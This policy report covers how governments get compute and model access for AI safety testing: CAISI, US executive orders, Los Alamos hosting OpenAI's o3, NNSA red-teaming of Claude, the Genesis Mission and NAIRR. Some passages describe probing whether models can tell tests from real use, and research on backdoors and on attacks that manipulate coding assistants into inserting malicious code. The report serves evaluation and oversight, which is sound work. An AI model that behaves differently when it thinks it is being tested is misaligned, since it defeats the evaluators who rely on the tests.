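| Own a machine the size of Isambard-AI | $60 million |

Renting by the hour is cheapest, but a provider may insist on a longer contract. In that case, a small cluster of CAISI's own would cost about the same as renting, and CAISI could use it all year for research and unpublished tests. The figure for owning is probably too low, because H200s cost more than Isambard-AI's chips and a small buyer may pay more for each one. A national supercomputer would cost six times CAISI's entire budget and stand almost idle if CAISI were its only user.

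### Access to closed models

CAISI tested American closed models through cloud services run for the developers' customers, but it did not test quite what those customers get. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it measured the full abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, because refusals could have hidden what the models were able to do. CAISI needed special access for this.

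CAISI, like UK AISI, gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the results. According to CIO Dive, NIST announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well in May 2026, then took the announcement down without explanation.

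President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long.

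Developers can refuse to have their models tested. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order explicitly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. They add that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which resources the agencies would use for the testing.

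Outsiders know little about how the system works. In September 2026, after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) calls this a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

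The government sometimes compels AI developers to act. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. This is much stronger leverage over a developer than UK AISI has gained from Isambard-AI, and it came from government authority rather than from chips.

### The changes of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the findings to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but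 it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Five days later Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal AI policy. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

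CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties still include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its position in the government is less settled. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics worry that the White House could then soften or bury findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money.

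| Measure | What it covers | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Tests before and after release | Only companies that choose to sign |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified hacking tests and up to 30 days of early access | Federal agencies, but not developers |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody, legally |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of federal policy | No company |

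None of this gives CAISI a right to test a model, while the European Union can demand access by law. CAISI may have more influence when the government is a customer. It has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate models before they are adopted for the government's shared AI service, USAi. This gives developers that want federal business a commercial reason to cooperate.

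### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) relayed the story in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. In November ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why.

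CAISI's list of publications contradicts the broadest version of this claim. The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. More recent entries include advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark in October through a partnership with the centre.

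All three assessments, however, cover Chinese models. American models appear in them only for comparison, and the centre has listed no separate assessment of an American model since the reported instruction. The most likely explanation is that the administration stopped reports on American models and allowed the rest. That instruction seems to have been separate from Executive Order 14409, since neither Levi and colleagues nor the Congressional Research Service mentions a publishing ban among the order's terms.

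The most capable models are American and closed. If CAISI finds a serious problem in one of them, the public may never hear about it. Government ownership of the test machines would not change that, since the same officials would still decide what to release.

### The case for government machines

Classified testing is probably the best reason for an American evaluator to have its own chips. A test that shows how well a model attacks military networks may be useful to an attacker, so the NSA has good reason to keep it off ordinary commercial servers. But the government can also rent secure computing, and Amazon has run a top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014. The NSA has also been buying supercomputers since the 1950s and may already have suitable machines. CAISI leads only unclassified tests, so it has less need for its own chips.

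In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu raises another problem with the classified tests. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes giving the assessments to research centres that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Her proposal would make the tests more independent without a new national supercomputer.

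Renting also makes an evaluator depend on companies that may have a stake in the results. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) all rent out chips and build models. A cloud company could forbid experiments that involve hacking, or try to learn what is in a secret benchmark. CAISI could reduce this risk by renting from a company that does not build frontier models, such as CoreWeave, though CoreWeave's largest customers do build them. The risk remains for closed models whichever company CAISI rents from, because the test questions go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

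The March 2026 chip shortage is a better argument for guaranteed capacity. CAISI would need about 64 chips to test a large model quickly, and many providers had none to rent that month. A small cluster would cost roughly $700,000 a year, or 7% of CAISI's budget, and would be reasonable insurance, though a long-term rental contract would also work. The government could instead borrow time on a national laboratory's supercomputer, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of commercial ones.

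### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stricter laws that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

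The evaluators inside the laboratories would almost certainly use the developer's computing power, because an unreleased model already runs on it and moving the weights would create another chance for someone to steal them. The chips might belong to neither the government nor the developer, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs. A test would use very little of the developer's compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using enough to provide 22,000 GPU-hours, the higher estimate for a test like CAISI's, in about a minute.

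An evaluator who depends on the developer's chips could still be hindered if the developer was slow to provide them or watched every experiment. A law could address delays by guaranteeing evaluators a fixed number of GPU-hours and letting them report any interference. Hiding the experiments from a developer that runs the servers would be harder. The government would need the weights on a machine outside the developer's control, with security good enough that the developer would accept the transfer or Congress would be willing to require it. The Congressional Research Service already warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target, and the weights would be far more valuable to attackers than those details.

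## US national laboratories: company models on government machines

In 2025 OpenAI put one of its closed models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three nuclear weapons laboratories that work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. If owning a machine helps a government test closed models at all, it should help most here, because the laboratory can query the model without sending anything to the developer.

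### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its partnership with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company agreed to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series model, which reasons through a problem before answering, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration.

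Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, just under half as many as Isambard-AI. In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, disease and the electricity grid. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, and by late August 2025 it was running OpenAI's o3, according to a second announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

An official explained in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the laboratory had always meant to put Venado on its secure network. But scientists without a security clearance lost access to the AI supercomputer about a year after it opened. Los Alamos planned another machine for basic research in 2026. NNSA (2026) describes plans for two new machines there, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build with Nvidia chips.

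The weights of o3 are almost certainly on the laboratory's own hardware, because Venado is on a classified network with no open connection to the internet and so cannot query OpenAI's ordinary servers. But having a copy of the weights does not leave the laboratory free to use them as it likes. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only its own software can load them, and a licence can forbid the customer to copy or retrain the model. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms that the model is on Venado, but neither it nor Los Alamos's August announcement gives any such terms.

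Hosting a model uses only a small fraction of a supercomputer. Even if o3 had a trillion weights, it would need only about 16 GH200s, or 0.6% of Venado. Serving thousands of scientists would take more copies, but a tester could manage with a few servers in a secure room. Los Alamos's security and cleared staff probably mattered more to the project than the size of its machine.

### What a hosted copy makes possible

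A government with its own copy of a closed model could do several things that a customer of the developer's online service cannot. Most of them depend on the terms of its agreement with the developer as well as on the hardware.

| What a government might want to do | Through the developer's public service | With a copy on its own machine | In Los Alamos's August 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
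| Ask questions that contain secrets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep testing the same version | Until the developer retires it | As long as the licence allows | Not mentioned |
| Study the numbers inside the model | No | If its staff can read the weights | Not mentioned |
| Retrain the model or remove safeguards | As far as the developer permits | If its staff can alter the weights | Not mentioned |
| Carry on after the developer withdraws | No | Technically yes, but perhaps not legally | Not mentioned |

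Los Alamos can now clearly use secret data. For example, it planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to work on "effective guardrails against biological threats". The biological work might include testing AI models, but the laboratory presented o3 mainly as a tool for its scientists. A hosted copy would also suit classified benchmarks such as the NSA's hacking tests, because the developer would never see the questions.

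Studying a model's internals could be more valuable to a safety tester. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. They could give it a thousand test questions and a thousand ordinary ones, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new questions, the model's internals contain information about the difference, even if its answers never mention a test. The researchers could then suppress that signal and see whether the model behaves worse.

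UK AISI could not do this with GPT-5 or read its full reasoning. A laboratory that runs a model might be able to record all of its reasoning, unless the developer's software hides it. But the developer could also run the probe itself and share the results, or let a visiting evaluator run it. A government machine is most useful when the government doesn't trust the developer to do either honestly, but that is also when the developer has the least reason to hand over readable weights.

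It would be technically possible to keep running a copy on Venado if OpenAI ended the partnership, but the copy would become less useful because it would not improve and newer models soon overtake old ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running. GPT-5.5 followed less than a year after GPT-5, and by CAISI's estimates, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed it by about the same amount. An old copy could still help scientists with their work and let evaluators repeat an earlier experiment exactly, but it would reveal little about the risks of a newly released model.

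Los Alamos probably could not use its copy of OpenAI's model to put much pressure on the company. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement voluntarily, and at the end of 2025 it was using more than 600 times as much computing power as Venado. OpenAI has reason to keep the laboratories happy, because government work is prestigious and may lead to larger contracts, but it would have much the same reason if they used its models in a secure commercial cloud.

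### Nuclear risk tests with Anthropic

NNSA had already tested another company's closed models in a classified environment. In April 2024 its staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, testing whether they could get it to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic says this was the first time a frontier AI company had worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a top-secret environment. The pilot, which was to run until February 2025, later also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

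The model probably ran on Amazon's hardware. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the project, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Amazon already ran a top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies. If the model did run on Amazon's hardware, NNSA could keep its questions secret without owning the computer or Anthropic giving its weights to a government laboratory.

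NNSA mainly contributed knowledge that no AI company could have bought or gained by hiring. A student asking how fission works and someone designing a bomb may use many of the same words. The details that distinguish them are often classified, so Anthropic's ordinary staff could not have known which answers were dangerous. Even a very thorough test by outsiders might have missed an important detail or flagged something found in any physics textbook.

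After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on safeguards, as Anthropic explains in its account of the project. They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they did it:

1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might involve nuclear risk.
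2. Anthropic used the list to develop the classifier.
3. The partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, which avoided using customers' private conversations.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged those prompts correctly and helped to refine it.

Anthropic then began using the classifier on real conversations with Claude. The company said it was working well, though it can still flag innocent conversations. Three hundred prompts is a small test for a classifier used on conversations with a very large number of users, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting good results. Anthropic also planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build something similar with NNSA.

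This is better evidence of government influence over a developer than the Venado partnership, because Anthropic changed how it runs its product. NNSA's list let Anthropic make the change without seeing the secrets behind the list. The influence came from NNSA's expertise and Anthropic's willingness to cooperate, and it would have been much the same whoever owned the chips.

Los Alamos also worked with OpenAI to develop tests of how scientists can safely use AI models that handle images and sound as well as text in a biology laboratory. In an "AI Jam Session", more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and reported on the quality of the answers. Biologists and physicists can often spot subtle errors that a general-purpose benchmark would miss.

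### Machines shared with vendors

The Department of Energy has also changed how it acquires supercomputers. During ASCI, it bought machines for its own laboratories and decided who used them. In October 2025 it announced partnerships in which chip and cloud companies would help pay for machines at the laboratories and get something in return.

These machines now serve the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a month later. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the department to combine its own supercomputers and rented, secure commercial clouds into one shared computing platform. Scientists will use it to train models on federal research data and to automate experiments.

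| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | How the department gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD GPUs | AMD shares the investment | Running since November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD GPUs | Competitive purchase from HPE and AMD | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia GPUs | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Still in planning in June 2026 |
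| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Still in planning in June 2026 |

Amir (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, that Lux was the first Genesis machine to open. The partners had hoped to have it running early in the year, and AMD later expected funded projects to start in October. Lux still opened thirteen months after it was announced, which is fast for a government supercomputer. Discovery, which the department is buying through an ordinary competition, will take about three years.

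Lux's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic matches that of about 10,000 H100s, or nearly two Isambard-AIs. It ranked 14th in the TOP500 in November 2026. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux for the Department of Energy, expects it to supply 3.5 million node-hours a year. Each node has eight GPUs, so this is 28 million GPU-hours, or about 80% of what 500 nodes would provide running continuously.

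The Genesis Mission gets half of those hours. The other half is for paying customers from government and industry. AMD will use some of that half to develop and test its own products, and offer some to partners it brings in. AMD gets a large machine on which to improve its chips and software and attract customers, while the department gets its half sooner than it might through a normal purchase.

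Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025) values the partnership for Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. That total does not show how much of Lux the public paid for. The Oak Ridge facility describes AMD as a co-investor, but does not give AMD's share of the cost or say who legally owns the hardware. Without that information, nobody outside the partnership can tell whether half the hours is a good return on the public's money.

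Sharing also limits what the government can do in an emergency. Paying customers can sign up for as long as five years, and the department may have to break or buy out their contracts if it suddenly needs the whole machine. It could take computing hours from Genesis projects more easily, but those projects account for only half of Lux. The British government, by contrast, can pause any project on Isambard-AI for urgent national needs.

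The Argonne partnership is much larger and further behind. Solstice would equal roughly 230,000 H100s, about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that construction of Equinox, the smaller system, would begin immediately, and Nvidia (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026. But in June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". If Lux was the first Genesis machine to open, Equinox cannot have opened before late November.

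It is not clear who will pay for Solstice or how the partners will divide its computing time. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* says the arrangement includes "industry investments and use cases", so companies will probably get some of that time, as they do on Lux. Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to chips it already had, so Argonne's scientists could use the company's machines while they waited for those planned for their own site.

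### Safety testing and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science, and Trump's order does not include testing AI models for danger among its aims. The order lists six priority fields: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Its security rules cover data protection, user vetting and compliance with export controls. These rules could stop a spy from stealing a model, but they would not reveal whether the model was dangerous.

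By July 2026 the Mission had chosen its first 278 projects. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. That is about 500 times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. The Mission's challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster. Some of the projects may well improve safety, though in a different way from testing frontier models before release. For example, a better system for spotting engineered viruses would help whether or not their designers had used AI.

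The Mission also competes with other science for money. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who leads it, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). This pressure gives the programme a strong incentive to use its computing time for scientific results it can show to Congress.

Neither the executive order nor Oak Ridge's description of Lux reserves any GPU-hours for safety testing. Reserving one per cent of the Genesis half of Lux, or 140,000 GPU-hours, would be enough for four tests a year of the kind that CAISI runs on Chinese models. Those tests would need about 88,000 GPU-hours by the higher estimate given earlier.

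CAISI could not easily buy so little compute through the paid route. The smallest purchase on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months, which is 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about 16 times what those four tests would need in a year. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.8 million, more than a quarter of CAISI's budget. CAISI would do better to ask the Department of Energy for a small share of the Genesis hours. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, joined the Mission in August (NIST, 2026), but two of its contributions run through other NIST centres, for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

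Lux would also be unsuitable for some tests. Like Frontier, Oak Ridge's existing flagship, it has a moderate level of security, which is enough for export-controlled data but not for classified work. An evaluator could test an open-weight model on Lux, but tests that use secret questions about nuclear weapons or military networks would have to run on a machine such as Venado or in a classified cloud. A developer worried about theft might also insist on classified-level security for its weights.

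The government could still use the Mission to improve its access to closed models. Trump's order requires the Department of Energy to write standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the department in December 2025 that leaves specific projects to later agreements, and Anthropic writes of "potential future arrangements" under the Mission. The department could use these agreements to ask for readable weights, full reasoning and the right to publish what its testers find. Developers already have far more chips than the laboratories, so they have less reason to accept such terms for computing time than for the laboratories' scientific data, instruments and nuclear expertise, which they would struggle to get elsewhere.

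## The NAIRR pilot and other compute credits for researchers

The national laboratories run company models for their own scientists. Safety researchers at American universities and non-profits can apply instead to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot offers government supercomputers and donated compute credits, and researchers have used both under one set of rules. Companies also donate access to their models.

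Safety was a consideration when the pilot began. The executive order in which President Biden told NSF to launch it also required developers to report large training runs. NSF (2024) expected later investment to support "the development of trustworthy AI".

### Machines, credits and donated models

NSF lists contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits. These are some of the main private offers:

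| Contributor | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud, as part of a $30 million package |
| Microsoft | $20 million of credits for its Azure cloud, and access to models |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
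| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

OpenAI's offer is the only one in this table meant for safety research, and it is worth about 2% as much as the computing time that Nvidia and Microsoft promised. IBM separately offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety.

The best-known estimate of public compute comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2024 CSET added up the peak speeds of six government-funded systems and got 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 billion billion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, about as much as 5,000 H100s.

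NAIRR users got only a small part of this, because the systems also served many other scientists. CSET found that the pilot had given out about 3.3 million hours, some counted per GPU and some per node. The hours it could match to a system came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Dividing this by the systems' combined speed gives the time they would have needed to do all that work:

3.2 × 10^24 operations ÷ 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second ≈ 850,000 seconds, or about 10 days

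All the early projects together therefore had the equivalent of ten days on the six systems. The true figure was somewhat higher, since CSET left out 750,000 hours that it could not match to a system. It also left out anything that joined the pilot after April 2024. But it assumed that every chip ran at full speed, which almost never happens, and it did not check whether each system had enough memory for large models.

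Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the 3.77 exaFLOPS of capacity, but the laboratory shut it down in November 2024. The other five systems together had the computing power of only about 600 H100s.

Newer machines have since made up part of the loss. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a slide deck by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), lists 1,360 H100-generation GPUs on government-funded machines, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI. NAIRR projects share some of these machines with other NSF users.

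The donated cloud services were no more dependable. The same slides appear to list Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause" in January 2026. If so, the largest donation of computing time was unavailable two years after the launch, at least temporarily. NSF could not make Nvidia continue its donation or make the Department of Energy keep Summit open. Government ownership protected NAIRR users only as long as the department wanted to run Summit.

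In April 2025 projects were using about 80% of the partners' contributions, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). The rest went unused despite high demand for compute, perhaps because a donation tied to one company's product or one subject suits fewer people than plain GPU-hours do. Antypas, who ran the NSF office in charge of the pilot, still thought the partnership gave researchers a much richer choice than public machines alone. By April 2025, 266 projects had government resources and 172 had industry ones, with some using both.

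### How researchers get time

Applying for NAIRR time is much simpler than applying for a research grant. Dahan and colleagues describe the process as it stood in January 2026:

1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the GPU-hours or credits needed.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative of every provider matches the successful projects to machines or credits, and may reduce the amount.
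4. The researcher hears within three months and then waits one to three weeks for an account.

Projects have 12 months to use their computing time. A researcher who only wants to test software can ask for a start-up award, which lasts up to three months and takes at most two weeks to review. Only people working in the United States can apply, but they don't need to be citizens to use most of the machines.

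The matching committee includes company staff, which matters to safety researchers because a team that plans to break the safeguards of a donor's model may not want that donor to read its proposal. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, an advantage of public machines that AI companies cannot easily match with their own credits.

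Researchers on both sides of the pilot must also make their results openly available. This is normally a good condition for public support, but it is a problem for a team that finds a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model, because the team would have good reason to keep the details private. Such a team would do better to work with UK AISI or CAISI, or to pay for its own compute.

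The pilot grew quickly. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that the first round supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF systems and eight on Department of Energy systems. By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports a total of more than 600 research teams in early 2026, and by September NSF counted more than 800 projects.

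### Safety among the pilot's priorities

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave top priority to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It listed five examples: testing AI systems, making them more accurate and less biased, making them easier to interpret, protecting them from attack, and ensuring that they respect human values and safety guarantees. The pilot would consider projects in healthcare, the environment and education "secondarily".

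Applications of AI soon became more prominent. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes a later call whose aims included treating cancer, managing farms and power grids, improving manufacturing and responding to climate change. By January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas. The first covered methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The others were automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and workforce training.

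The NAIRR pilot is a clearer case of mission drift than Isambard-AI. Safety was the main theme in 2024 but only half of one of six themes in 2026. Safety researchers can still apply, and interpretability researchers have a better claim than most because the pilot names their field. But a reviewer who scores proposals by how well they fit the focus areas now has many more reasons to prefer a project on crops or fusion. NSF needed only to rewrite the call to redirect both the public machines and the donated credits.

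NSF's totals do not separate safety projects from the rest. The pilot posts every project's title and abstract, but any count of safety projects depends on how one defines safety. For example, a project on making medical images more private might count as trustworthy AI, though it has little to do with frontier models.

The projects that NSF and the universities have publicised include at least four with a clear connection to safety or security:

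- A University of Washington team studied how to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- A University of Utah team tested whether compressed language models remain accurate and reliable. It had 20,000 hours on Delta, an Illinois supercomputer, according to the University of Utah.
- Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code that looks normal.
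- Northeastern University is building a service for studying the internals of large models.

The last two are among the five projects NSF featured in its two-year review. The others concern farm pests, cancer treatment and whether AI can untie knots. NSF probably chose the five to show the programme's range, so two out of five is a poor guide to the share of safety work among its more than 800 projects.

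### A permanent centre without new machines

NSF had planned to end the pilot in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). Instead it decided to make NAIRR permanent, and in September it announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The centre will run a single website for applicants, coordinate the providers, train users and gradually take over the pilot's work.

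The San Diego centre's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), gives the value of the award as $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. NSF's notice does not give a figure, but $35 million matches the maximum in its call for bids. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years.

None of the money is for compute. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out spending it on research, on competitions for new resources, or on buying or running the machines that researchers use. At $2.35 an hour, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, $7 million would rent about 3 million GPU-hours a year. NAIRR will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to offer, though researchers should find it easier to use.

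The pilot's wider funding has not clearly grown either. Congress provided $30 million for it in the 2026 spending bill, according to the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on 23 January (James, *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS*, 2026). Davies and Vipra give the same $30 million figure for the government's original contribution. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full NAIRR over six years.

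The next budget could be tighter. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for $655 million for AI as a whole, down 32% from $965 million in 2025, although it also promises to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. Congress may well ignore the request, since in 2026 it gave NSF more than twice what the president had asked for. But Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the operations centre in September 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

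The new centre's goals still include interpretability, security and trust. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, described the centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission, so safety researchers will probably keep competing with projects that use AI for science.

### Cloud bills and data charges

American science agencies already had some experience of renting commercial cloud computing when the NAIRR pilot began. NSF's CloudBank gives researchers one place to get and manage credits for several commercial clouds. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), which helps to run CloudBank, planned to connect it to NAIRR. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a larger programme, STRIDES, which buys cloud services from three companies for NIH's own institutes and the researchers they fund.

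By May 2026, more than 3,000 research programmes had spent more than $250 million through STRIDES, according to slides from the Cloud Forum (2026), a meeting of people who manage cloud services for universities. The slides include no estimate of what NIH saved.

Researchers could overspend their NIH cloud budgets without knowing it, because they often waited more than a month to learn what they had spent. Each cloud company had its own billing system, and NIH staff combined the reports largely by hand. If a student mistakenly left a server with eight H100s running for a 31-day month at $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $14,000. NIH has since built a website that shows costs one to two weeks after the month ends and highlights accounts near or over their limit.

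A supercomputer centre normally gives each project a fixed number of hours and each job a time limit, so a forgotten job stops by itself. It may waste some of the project's allocation, but nobody receives an unexpected bill. Credits can work similarly if the provider cuts off service when they run out. The risk of an unexpected bill is greatest when the provider can charge a credit card or a university's budget.

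Data can also cost more than researchers expect. Northwestern University keeps data it seldom needs in Amazon's cheapest storage, but Amazon charges separately for storing, requesting, retrieving and moving files. Northwestern's staff found the bills so hard to predict that they negotiated a deal to pay about twice the normal price for storage and nothing for retrieval. The deal costs about the same as standard pricing if researchers retrieve 2% of the data each month, and less if they retrieve more.

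Large buyers can get better terms. OCRE, a joint purchasing scheme for research institutions, covered 1,200 of them in 29 countries and $155 million of cloud spending in 2025. Its agreements waive the fees for moving data out of the cloud. Governments can therefore gain some bargaining power over prices and contract terms by renting compute together, but this doesn't give them influence over how companies develop AI.

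### India's subsidised rental

India has taken renting much further than the United States. Its government invites private data centres to offer GPUs at agreed prices, then pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme had more than 38,000 GPUs, and users paid an average of about ₹65 an hour, or roughly 75 US cents. An H100 cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract at the time, but India's average also covers cheaper chips.

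The government did not have to build data centres, and it can add newer chips as providers buy them. Take-up is hard to judge from the number of GPUs on offer, because providers can list chips that nobody has booked. One large user was Sarvam AI, a start-up that the government chose to build an Indian language model. It received 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of about ₹99 crore (₹990 million). If the chips ran continuously, that would be about 18 million GPU-hours, subsidised at around ₹55 per hour.

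Sarvam's award was more than twice the 8 million GPU-hours in Britain's 2026 science call, so renting can support very large projects if the government is willing to pay. India has mainly used this approach to develop its own models and industry. A government could also use it to give safety researchers compute, by subsidising their projects at a higher rate or reserving hours for them.

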